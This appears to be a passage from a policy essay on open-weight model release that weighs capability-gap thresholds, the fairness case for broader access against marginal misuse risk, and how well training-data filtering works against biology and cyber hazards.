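A rule based on the size of the capability gap does worst, because it is the only one under which withheld models could be used to justify a big jump. A fixed threshold for severe dangers, raised only when defences improve, seems more promising when combined with a delay for models near the threshold. Comparisons with existing open models would still help decide how much testing a model needs and how urgently defenders should act.

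### Who gains from a narrower gap

These rules are all meant to prevent harm, but a wide gap also concentrates power, which is one reason HELM calls on the field to track it. If a few companies have abilities nobody else can match, they decide which questions researchers can study and which businesses can build on the technology. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights make it easier for new firms to compete, let communities in developing regions adapt models to their needs, and give more people influence over how AI is governed. On this view, a wide gap is unfair in itself, and a norm should favour more access as the gap grows.

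Publishing weights shares power unevenly, since mostly people who already have money and engineers gain direct control of a model as large as Kimi K3. Everyone else benefits indirectly, through cheaper hosting and more competition. Lower prices, public computing centres and outside members on review boards could also share some of the power without giving attackers a copy of the weights. But none of these would protect a foreign company from another shutdown like Fable 5's as well as having its own copy would.

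The fairness argument and the marginal risk argument conflict most when the gap between frontier and accessible models is wide, because publishing a frontier model then adds the most danger and also does the most to spread power. When the gap is narrow, publishing has little effect on either. The size of the gap therefore indicates how much is at stake in a decision to publish, but not whether to publish.

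The kinds of abilities in which the leading model surpasses accessible ones matter more than the size of the gap. If it is ahead mainly in translation, teaching and legal drafting, fairness should usually take priority and access should be wide, because few people could do severe harm with those skills. If it is ahead in biology or hacking, vetted access is the better way to share it until defences improve.

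A general model has both kinds of ability, so developers would need a way to release one without the other. Tse and colleagues report that removing hazardous material from the training data is among the most durable defences, and that it need not harm performance on unrelated tasks. Partial filtering seems to achieve little, however. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. Even thorough filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later. Filtering is probably less useful in cybersecurity, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming ability that users want the model to have.
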